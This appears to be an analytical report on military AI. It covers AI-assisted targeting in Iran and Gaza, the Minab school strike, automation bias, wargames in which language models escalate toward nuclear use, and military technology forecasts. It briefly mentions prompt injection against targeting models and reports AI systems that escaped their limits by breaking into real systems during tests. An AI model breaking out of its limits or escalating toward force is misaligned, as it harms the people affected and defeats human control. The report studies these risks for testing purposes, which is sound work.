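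Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They put the total at 13,000 strikes in 38 days. According to Klare, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets rather than strikes. The two counts can differ because one target may need several strikes.

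It is also unclear how many of these targets the software found. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that on the first day US forces worked from a target list that Central Command had long maintained. Ranking an air base already on that list is much easier than finding a hidden missile launcher. After ten days the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS attributes this partly to the need to rest crews and maintain aircraft, and adds that the original list was probably running out and staff needed time to validate new targets.

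The most recent public figures on Maven's accuracy date from 2024, when the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested it against human analysts. Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time and the analysts 84 per cent. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. These results do not establish that 40 per cent of the 13,000 targets in Iran, or 5,200, were wrong.

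That calculation would be a mistake. The software was tested on recognising objects in images, and Nordot, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes the task as identifying a tank. A single accuracy figure can combine missed tanks, which nobody attacks, with buses mistaken for tanks, whose passengers may die. Many of the targets in Iran were fixed sites that planners already knew about, so striking them did not depend on recognising a vehicle in a photograph. The software has changed since 2024, so the test result may no longer apply. The formula also starts with everything the software recommended, but the 13,000 are targets that US forces struck after human review.

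| Part of the formula | Lavender in Gaza | Maven in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 37,000 people at the peak, according to officers | Unknown; US forces struck about 13,000 targets |
| Error rate | About 10 per cent, from one sample | Unknown; the 2024 test covered image recognition |
| Share of errors missed | Disputed; nearly all, if the officers are right | Unknown |
| Wrong recommendations approved | Up to about 3,700 | Nobody can calculate it from public data |

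Kane and Chaudhry write that no one inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications in the campaign were correct. The Pentagon may hold records they have not seen. An analyst without such records should leave the error rate blank, because a made-up figure would look like a measurement.

Speed can increase the number of errors even when the software improves. Steckler quotes an official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, who said that computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that Claude raised it to 5,000. Twenty reviewers working ten hours a day would have two hours for each target at 100 a day, but less than two and a half minutes at 5,000. Suppose the faster software also halved the error rate, from 4 to 2 per cent, but the hurried reviewers missed half the errors instead of a tenth.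 They would then approve 50 wrong targets a day, up from 0.4. These staffing and error figures are invented, but they show why an analyst cannot judge a faster system by its accuracy alone.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts are higher. Egypt Independent cites Iranian state media reports that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

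To decide whether a strike like this was an AI error, an analyst can trace where the false information came from. In this case the information was years out of date. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the two, the watchtowers came down, and the school gained public entrances and a sports field. By February 2026 public satellite images clearly showed a civilian building, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still had it coded as part of the base. According to The New York Times (2026), officers at Central Command used this data to create the strike coordinates.

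Several people had a chance to catch the mistake. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. It says that others missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources, who said that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

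The mistake would have been an AI error if the software had misread correct records, for instance by classifying a school as a barracks. No public evidence shows that this happened. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. But Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment which found that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. O'Connor reported in November that accounts of the strike blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The software may therefore have passed on an error already in the records and helped staff approve the target quickly.

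The Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November. The evidence so far supports recording stale intelligence as the cause and listing the software's contribution as unresolved. The strike could have happened without AI. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls a US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

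The cause of an error determines how to fix it. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, 20 because of old records and 10 because the software misread an image. Perfect image recognition would still leave 20 errors. Old data was a problem in Gaza. Human Rights Watch found data online, apparently from the Israeli military's system for monitoring evacuations, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census.

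### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias raises the share of errors that reviewers miss. This can happen even with a mature system. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Patriots were running in a largely automatic mode, which had conditioned their operators to trust the system's output. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that operators could not challenge the sensor readings once the assumptions built into the system had failed. The crews therefore needed a second source of information and enough time to consult it, not just a reminder to be sceptical.

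Some people follow a machine because they do not check other evidence within easy reach, while others see that the evidence contradicts the machine and follow the machine anyway. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, include the second behaviour in their definition of automation bias and warn that this bias can erode a user's control over an AI system. A better display might help people who do not check the evidence, but it would do less for those who have already seen and dismissed it.

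Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a survey experiment with 9,000 people in nine countries to study who is most likely to over-trust AI, a tendency known as automation bias. They registered their hypotheses in advance and gave participants national security scenarios that resembled current and likely uses of AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty and people's general trust in AI also affected the results.

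These findings may partly explain why the CSET team found contradictory evidence on whether users trust machines too little or too much. They also suggest that a short introductory course could make some operators trust machines more. But survey participants do not have hundreds of targets waiting or a commander asking for more, so the experiment cannot measure the share of errors a real targeting staff would miss.

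The kind of warning people receive also seems to matter. In an experiment on hiring decisions, participants who learned about the system's errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, while those who were told about their responsibility did not. If the same is true of targeting, showing officers examples of the software's mistakes would work better than reminding them they are accountable.

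US targeting doctrine already requires staff to positively identify the target, estimate the civilian harm and obtain a legal review before a commander approves a strike. Kane and Chaudhry point out that these checks work only if analysts have time to do them seriously. In a related argument, witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

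### What a proper test measures

Kane and Chaudhry recommend that independent testers compare the software with human analysts on real operational data, try to deceive the software, and observe how carefully operators check its output when working at the speed of a real campaign. Each test would help estimate part of the formula.

Testers need to compare the software with analysts because people also make mistakes. Both should work on the same cases, in good weather and bad, and testers should count false alarms separately from missed targets. They should also check whether the software's stated confidence matches its results. Air Force Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting program that in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. An officer who relied on that score would have had little reason to look more closely.

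Testers also need enough cases to detect rare errors. If they run 300 trials and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, which would mean 130 wrong recommendations out of 13,000. As a rule of thumb, dividing 3 by the number of error-free trials gives an upper limit on the error rate with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would therefore take about 3,000 trials without an error.

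Tests of how well a system handles deception should reflect what a real enemy would do. Steckler describes how Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable and plywood decoys, fake bunkers, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Language models need additional tests. An enemy could plant text in a document to get the model to treat it as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. Models can also invent facts. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test on which frontier models gave made-up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. These rates do not apply directly to targeting, where the model works from intelligence reports, but the wide range is a good reason to test each model on the job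 it will do.

To measure how well operators scrutinise recommendations, a test team could add known errors to a realistic stream of recommendations without telling the operators which ones they are. If operators approve 20 out of 50 planted errors, they miss about 40 per cent, although with so few cases the true share could be from about 26 to 54 per cent. The team should repeat the exercise at several speeds. If operators miss 10 per cent of the errors at 100 targets a day and 50 per cent at 1,000, the commander knows how much the extra speed weakens scrutiny. The planted errors should include outdated records as well as misread images, since operators may be much better at spotting one kind than the other.

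Testers would have to repeat this work with each new version of a model. A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, even though the department has cut the offices that would do the testing.

Tests before use also cannot replace checks after a strike. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported in March that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

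### Whether AI can reduce civilian harm

Supporters of AI targeting argue that people make deadly mistakes too, especially when tired, angry or overloaded with information. An Israeli officer who used Lavender told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Software does not grieve or lose concentration, and it can compare far more records than a person.

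Maven could also serve as a second check on analysts. In the 2024 test, Maven was wrong 40 per cent of the time and the analysts 16 per cent. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about the same object only 6.4 per cent of the time (0.40 × 0.16), and requiring their answers to match before a strike would prevent many errors. In practice their mistakes would overlap, because smoke and camouflage make an object harder for both to recognise. Automation bias would weaken the check further, because an analyst who sees Maven's output first may agree with it. Analysts should therefore record their own judgement before seeing Maven's output.

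The Decoder also describes hopes that AI could close the gaps between military databases that investigators found after the Minab strike. A program might have matched the analyst's old note with the target file, or noticed that a supposed military building had a sports field and public entrances. Lewis thinks such tools are possible but says armed forces rarely ask for them. In his experience, civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that merely copies existing tasks can make the same error faster.

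There is much less evidence that AI has reduced civilian harm. RUSI accepts that AI could make targeting more accurate, but finds that Israel has used it in Gaza more for speed. The analysts outperformed the software in the Maven test, and neither the Gaza nor the Iran figures compare civilian deaths with and without AI. Practitioners in Ukraine are also cautious, and every Ukrainian drone maker that Military Times interviewed, including Matviyuk's company, said it always leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

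Anyone claiming an improvement also needs to specify whether they mean harm per strike or total harm. If AI halved civilian deaths per strike but commanders carried out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by 50 per cent. Such a campaign might still be justified if it ended a war sooner, but that would need separate evidence, and the war with Iran was continuing almost nine months after it began.

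The Pentagon could test a harm-prevention tool on its past target lists without putting anyone at risk. It would run the tool on files on sites whose actual use investigators have since established, including the one for Minab, then count how many schools and hospitals the tool found and how many military sites it wrongly marked as civilian. Giving the same files to analysts without the tool would show whether the tool catches mistakes that people miss.

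## Testing whether current systems could escalate a crisis

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows more intense than any side intended. A military AI system can contribute to it even when it identifies every target correctly, because the other side still has to interpret what the system did. Analysts have few real cases to study, so most of their evidence comes from wargames, in which people or AI models play the leaders and commanders of states in a crisis.

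### How existing systems could make a crisis worse

Speed is the most familiar danger. An officer who must approve an air defence system's fire can first consider whether an incoming missile is an attack, a test or an accident, but in automatic mode the system may fire before anyone has done so. If both sides use automatic systems, the systems can exchange fire before either government knows that shooting has begun. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of such "flash wars".

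Machines can also misread signals. Governments use military moves to send messages, and a warship that approaches a disputed island and then stops short shows both resolve and restraint. A program built to detect approaching warships may register only the approach. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) concludes that machines will probably understand deterrence signals less well than people do, especially signals of de-escalation.

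An opponent may also be unsure who or what ordered an action. Some scholars argue that automatic weapons strengthen deterrence because an attacker cannot hope that a leader will lose their nerve. Konaev and colleagues point out that this works only if the attacker believes the weapons are in automatic mode. An outsider can't easily tell which mode an Aegis ship is in, and rivals have little reason to trust each other's word. After a shot, the same doubt may lead a government to treat a machine's reaction as a deliberate attack, or to dismiss a deliberate warning as a malfunction.

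### The RAND wargame and the South China Sea

RAND researchers saw the speed of autonomous systems cause problems in a wargame with human players. The players for the United States and Japan set their air defences to fully autonomous and linked them together to show China that they would not back down. When North Korea unexpectedly fired a missile over Japan, the defences engaged the missile and also launched counterfire against North Korea, which escalated the crisis.

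One game can show that such a chain of events is possible, but not how likely it is. Only part of the risk is clearly near-term. Armed forces have long used automatic interception, but automatically firing on the launch site is a separate step. An analyst would need to find out whether any force has authorised it. If none has, a change of orders and a software link might be enough to create the danger.

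Konaev and colleagues at CSET work through a second case on paper, set in the South China Sea. The US Navy has no local shore bases there, and China watches the area with radars, underwater sensors and unmanned vessels. The Navy could use unmanned boats as decoys to draw Chinese forces away from crewed ships. The team judged that boats already on or near the market could do some of this work.

A decoy is more dangerous when it fools an autonomous system than when it fools a person. A Chinese officer who mistakes a decoy for a warship can still hold fire, perhaps to avoid revealing a position or starting a war, but an autonomous system will attack because its designers built it to engage that kind of target. The problem is harder under water, where autonomous vehicles lack reliable communication with a human supervisor.

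Other observers think unmanned patrols would make crises "more likely but less dangerous", because a state is less likely to fight over a lost machine than over dead sailors. Whether the overall risk rises or falls depends on the size of each effect. If crewed patrols cause two incidents a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of leading to combat, the yearly risk is about 2 per cent. If unmanned patrols cause six incidents a year, the risk falls to 1.2 per cent when each incident carries a 0.2 per cent chance, but rises to 3 per cent when each carries a 0.5 per cent chance. Nobody has measured these rates, and the vignette is an argument about what could happen rather than a test.

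### Language models in simulated crises

AI could also escalate a crisis through advice. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of an officer at US European Command who feeds a language model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. If models tend to recommend force, their advice could make a headquarters more likely to use it, even if the models control no weapons. Researchers have tested for this tendency by having models run imaginary countries.

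In an influential early test in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time play eight countries over 14 simulated days. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiations to nuclear attack, and the researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. They tested five models, with ten runs from each of three starting points: a neutral world, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated early on. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, escalated most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common and violent or nuclear ones were rare.

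Rivera's team had no human players to compare with the models. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) recruited 107 national security experts to play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and separately had language models simulate the same teams. According to Payne's (2026) summary in *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their answers depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario.

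The human comparison is essential because people escalate in games too. In the simulations behind CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, most participants felt drawn to escalate even though they expected to gain little from it. Without human results, an analyst cannot tell whether the models are unusually aggressive or the game would make anyone aggressive.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 games between three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a fictional nuclear power. Every turn it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack.

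In 20 of the 21 games at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use, and in 16 at least one reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession or withdrawal. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

The figure of 20 games probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne counted every choice at or above a limited nuclear strike on his scale, but two of the higher steps are threats, such as targeting cities and demanding surrender. The rules also favoured escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. One briefing told the models that success required decisive nuclear action.

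Deadlines appeared to affect escalation strongly. GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear-use level in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, a team that tested the model only in games without a deadline would have judged it restrained.

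Payne also built accidents into the games. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knew that the escalation was unintended. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times, and in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action that an accident raised to the maximum. A model that escalates close to the maximum can therefore cause a disaster even if it never chooses the worst option.

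### What the newer tests add

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used far more data and a much simpler task. It gave eight models written scenarios with fixed answers, asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 responses. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers, and it was also the model most likely to choose no escalation.

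These rates look much lower than Payne's, but they are per answer, while his are per game. His games averaged about 31 decisions each. If a model chose a nuclear option in 8 per cent of its decisions, and each decision were independent, more than 90 per cent of such games would include at least one nuclear choice. This is only a rough guide, because real decisions in a crisis depend on each other, but it shows why analysts should not compare the two kinds of rate directly.

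The models were inconsistent, with all five runs giving the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. An officer who asked once could therefore get advice that the same model would contradict if asked again. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might reflect a sensible reading of a weak state's position or a stereotype, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

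Other experiments produced almost no escalation. In Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models facing three geopolitical scenarios in English could negotiate, match the opponent or escalate, and they escalated only once in more than 700 decisions. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border dispute between two nuclear powers in which AI players kept finding ways out of the conflict, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when the researchers gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

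Researchers have suggested several reasons for these differences. Payne suspects that training on human feedback makes some models restrained until the pressure becomes severe. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on training data, because published writing on nuclear strategy contains many threats and little about backing down. League and Dawson suggest that the goals of the game may matter most, although they made only a few runs and also let players write their own moves. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model, changing only the goal and the way players enter moves.

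Some games measure less than they appear to. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons, the other cannot retaliate, and launching always wins. A model that launches has found the best move under those rules, so its choice is weak evidence of what it would advise against a nuclear-armed opponent. The researchers presented the choice as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

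### Whether the simulations apply to real use

The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) objects that researchers have tested off-the-shelf models, the versions companies offer to the public, without adjusting their configuration, training or deployment. On this view, the results are weak evidence about responsible military use, and alarm over them could delay useful technology. The argument can be extended to staffing, since a model that plays a president alone has no officers to reject a bad idea.

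The article relies on Elbaum and Panter's experiment. They rebuilt Rivera's neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. When they told the model to think about de-escalation before acting, the average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, cut the score by up to 48 per cent. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

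These are large effects for such simple changes. The de-escalation instruction lowered the score on the last day from 11.1 to 6.5, so some escalation remained. No nuclear actions occurred in the ten runs with the instruction, but ten runs are too few to be reassuring. If one game in four led to a nuclear action, ten runs would show none about 6 per cent of the time. The scores also did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have done well.

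Later work supports the claim that configuration matters, but shows that it can make a model more aggressive as well as less aggressive. Jensen and colleagues found that adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices in three models. League and Dawson produced a similar change by introducing a new objective. Payne's models had to assess the risk of miscalculation before every move, much as Elbaum and Panter recommend, but they still escalated. During a real crisis, officers would add deadlines, threats and objectives to their requests, and these could counteract a calming instruction.

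The objection is therefore right that the simulations don't measure how often a real headquarters would escalate, because none of them used a model as an armed force had configured it, with human staff making the final choice. Nor do they show that such a headquarters would escalate less. A defence ministry that believes its own version of a model is safer should test that version under pressure, with the people who will use it.

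### Designing a useful exercise

The kind of wargame Konaev and colleagues recommended should include only near-term systems, with their current settings and known faults. For a language model, this means using the version, instructions and data access that staff have now. The organisers should use the same version throughout, because an update partway through would make it impossible to compare the early and late games.

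Serving officers and officials should play the wargame in teams that resemble a real staff. The organisers should randomly assign teams to work with or without AI and give them all the same crisis. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) used a similar design outside the military. It randomly assigned people who were deciding how much of £97 to give to charity to discuss the choice with an AI model, another person or nobody. Those who received advice stated a preference before the conversation and a decision after it. Wargame teams could do the same, which would show how often the AI changed their minds.

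Comparing degrees of autonomy is also practical. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to include both remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. A crisis exercise could likewise give some teams air defences that need approval to fire and other teams air defences that fire automatically.

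The organisers should also plant failures. Software might label a decoy as a warship, an automatic defence might fire at a third country's missile, or a language model might leave an offer of talks out of its summary. Teams without AI should receive the same false information from a human source. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the AI did the harm or the bad information did. Results might look like this, with invented numbers:

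| Share of teams that escalate | Correct information throughout | One planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20% | 30% |
| With AI | 22% | 50% |

Here AI adds only 2 percentage points when everything works. A planted error adds 10 points for teams without AI and 28 for teams with it, which might reflect automation bias. The commander would learn that the main problem is how staff handle the software's mistakes.

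After every turn, players should write down what they think the other side intended and whether a person ordered it. The organisers, who know the truth, can then count the misreadings. As in Payne's games, the organisers should tell only the responsible side that an action was an accident, then see whether that side explains this to its opponent and whether the opponent believes it. The rules should not award victory for escalating. Some teams should have a deadline or a fixed objective while others play the same crisis without one.

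The main expense is running the game with enough teams. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in escalation from 30 to 50 per cent of teams, the organisers would need about 93 teams in each group, or more than 700 people with four players to a team. With 20 teams in each group, they could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30 to 75 per cent. Short scenarios would help, as would a graded escalation score, which contains more information than a yes or no. The organisers could also have AI models play hundreds of trial games in hours to help find faults in the rules before officers take part.

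### What even a good exercise cannot show

An exercise starts with a crisis, so it cannot measure how often crises occur, and the overall risk depends heavily on that frequency. If AI raises the chance that a crisis escalates by 2 percentage points, a region with one crisis every two years would see one extra escalation a century, while a region with five crises a year would see one every ten years. AI might also change the number of crises, for instance by encouraging more unmanned patrols. An analyst would need records of real incidents to estimate that effect.

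Games also cannot measure how often very rare outcomes would occur. If no team used a nuclear weapon in 186 games, the true rate could still be about 1.6 per cent per game, which would be alarming in real crises. Panda and Reddie note that there are no nuclear wars between states to check the results against, and players know that nobody will die. League and Dawson say that games also tempt people to act, so players may escalate more readily than real leaders would.

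American officers playing China in a war game can only guess how Chinese commanders would react or which AI systems they would consult. The organisers can vary those guesses and see whether the results change. They can be more confident in a finding of low escalation if it holds under every plausible guess. If the result depends on one assumption about Chinese software, intelligence agencies know to investigate that assumption.

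## Forecasting when advanced systems will be built and fielded

A forecast about an advanced military system should give separate dates for when a working version will exist and when an armed force will use it regularly. These can be decades apart because a working system still faces barriers to fielding. A forecast of "AI drone swarms by 2032" is of little use to a defence ministry, because it could mean one successful trial or a swarm in every brigade.

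### How accurate past forecasts were

Researchers have rarely checked long-range military forecasts. One exception is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. They gathered 81 predictions, nearly all for 2020, from five sources published between 1991 and 2000: a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army study, a book of analysis and a war novel. They dropped predictions that were too vague to check and reworded the rest as plain statements, such as "a mortar round will be precision guided". Ten senior Army scientists then scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), making 637 assessments in all.

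The average score was 0.76. The 38 predictions about information technology, which covered sensors, cyber and electronic warfare, and command and control, averaged 0.87. The 43 about physical technology, such as weapons, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Thirty-six of the 38 information predictions scored at least 0.5, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. If both kinds were equally easy to predict, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 200 tries.

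Kott and Perconti cite an older study that found a similar pattern. Albright (2002) looked at forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 and judged about 80 per cent of those on computers and communications correct, compared with less than half of those in other fields. Albright's explanation was that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters only had to extend the trend.

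Fye and colleagues (2013) found much worse results for technology forecasts in general. According to Kott and Perconti, that study found that 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer-range ones did.

The two studies' results differ mainly because they define success differently. Fye's team counted a forecast as correct if its date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 predicted a robotic scout vehicle for 2020, and the first one appeared in 2010. Fye's team would mark the forecast wrong because 2010 falls outside their window of 2014 to 2026, while Kott and Perconti would mark it right because the vehicle existed by 2020.

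Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit, and they removed caveats such as "if research goes well" before scoring. The two sets of forecasts barely overlap in how far ahead they looked, since Fye's team excluded those that looked more than 20 years ahead. The results therefore don't contradict each other, and together they suggest that forecasters are fairly good at predicting what will exist in a generation but poor at predicting the year it will appear.

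Scoring forecasts only on whether a technology arrived by the predicted date also doesn't penalise forecasts that were too slow. If the technology arrives ten years early, the forecast counts as a success, even though a defence ministry that relied on it would have been unprepared.

### What the accuracy figure leaves out

For their figure of 76 per cent, Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as true if any technologically developed country had a finished system that had passed its tests (level 8 on the readiness scale), if a company offered one for sale, or if somebody used one, even experimentally. The figure is therefore not the chance that an armed force will have a predicted system. One prediction was that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Six of the eight scientists who judged it gave it full marks, yet armies still put crews in nearly all their tanks.

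Kott and Perconti deliberately left fielding out of their analysis. They argued that armed forces often wait for a military need before they field a technology, so technical progress and political events deserve separate forecasts. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they told a NATO audience that long-term forecasts can guide decisions about research and development. That use of their result is reasonable, since a research manager mostly needs to know what engineers will be able to build. An officer planning for a war in 2035 also needs to know what the enemy's units will have learned to use.

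The study did not count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them either. Kott and Perconti consider such a miss just as serious as a false prediction. One of their forecasters has since described his own misses. O’Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, graded the forecasts from his book of 2000, which had supplied 33 of the predictions in Kott and Perconti's study, more than any other source. He had rated 29 technologies by how fast they would advance over 20 years:

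| Forecast made in 2000 | Technologies | Rating unchanged in 2018 | Rating changed in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate progress | 19 | 17 | 2 moved faster |
| High progress | 8 | 0 | 7 moved more slowly, 1 faster |
| Revolutionary progress | 2 | 2 | 0 |

O'Hanlon considers his cautious overall view correct, and he left 19 of his 29 ratings unchanged. Most of those were forecasts that mature technologies, such as armour or jet engines, would improve only moderately. He changed all eight ratings in the middle of the scale, where a forecaster had to judge which promising technologies would advance as hoped. The ratings are subjective and he was assessing his own forecasts, but there is no obvious reason why that would make his record look worse.

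His most serious miss was in cyber security. He correctly forecast revolutionary progress in computers but did not foresee how vulnerable armed forces would become by relying on them. He now thinks this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the period. The scientists in Kott and Perconti's study gave predictions about cyber and electronic warfare an average score of 0.94, but that average leaves out developments the forecasters missed, so it can make the field look more predictable than it was.

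O'Hanlon found it hardest to predict how several technologies would combine and how military organisations would respond to them. Drones advanced faster than he expected partly because computers and other components became small enough to fit on many kinds of machine. The American military also wanted drones urgently after the attacks of September 2001, to search for al-Qaeda and strike without risking pilots.

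### The promise of a transparent battlefield

A forecast can also fail even when most of its parts come true. In the 1990s, American military leaders promised that sensors and computers would soon remove most of the uncertainty from war. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) recall in *Military Deception* that Admiral Bill Owens expected commanders to see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". Another leader promised that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". That period ended in 2025, and no armed force can do this.

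Predictions about sensing and collecting information were mostly right, scoring 0.95 in Kott and Perconti's study, the highest of any category. One difficulty was combining the data. A computer that receives radar returns, photographs and radio signals has to work out which come from the same vehicle, and to follow thousands of vehicles at once. Geist and Blumenthal found that the software for this worked fairly well when there was little clutter, but its performance fell quickly in harder conditions. Better sensors also do not guarantee that anyone will act on what they show, as the strike on the school in Minab demonstrated.

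Physics also limited what new sensors could do. In 2000, O'Hanlon disputed some enthusiasts' claim that such sensors would make the oceans transparent. He argued that no form of light or radio wave tends to penetrate more than 100 to 200 metres of water, and that sonar was already a mature technology. In 2018 he found that most anti-submarine warfare was still very hard.

The other difficulty was that the opponent could hide, jam and build decoys. Geist and Blumenthal expect AI to help the hiding side at least as much as the searching side, because a force knows its own equipment in detail and can train software to produce convincing fakes of it. Their view is also a forecast, and AI could turn out to be better at spotting fakes than at making them. But they are right that forecasts should account for an opponent's reaction. For example, "a network can find mobile missile launchers that China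 is trying to hide" deserves a lower probability than "a network can find mobile missile launchers."

### What security practitioners expect

Past accuracy is a weak guide to systems with no close precedent, so analysts also ask experts. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent had served in the US government, typically for about ten years (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026).

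The survey asked about "AGI-like" systems, meaning AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Of those who answered, 63 per cent expected such systems by 2032 and 80 per cent by 2035. The median forecast for AI that significantly surpasses people in every domain was 2038, though twenty respondents said this would never happen.

The median respondent saw a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, or about 4 per cent a year if the risk were constant. Respondents disagreed widely, and the middle half of their answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. They may also have been picturing different events, such as an AI system briefly escaping its limits or people permanently losing control of powerful AI. Several AI systems briefly escaped their limits in the summer of 2026, when they broke into real systems during tests. A forecast that covers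 both kinds of event will be hard to score in 2036.

The survey did not use a random sample. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and participants' referrals, and about a third of those invited completed the survey. All were based in the United States, and more than half named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. People already worried about AI may have been more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the questions, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people with a particular interest in AI risk.

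They also note that the timelines are close to those of professional forecasters, and take this as a sign that different groups can see the same leap in capability. The agreement may be weaker evidence than they suggest, since practitioners who follow AI policy probably read the professionals' forecasts.

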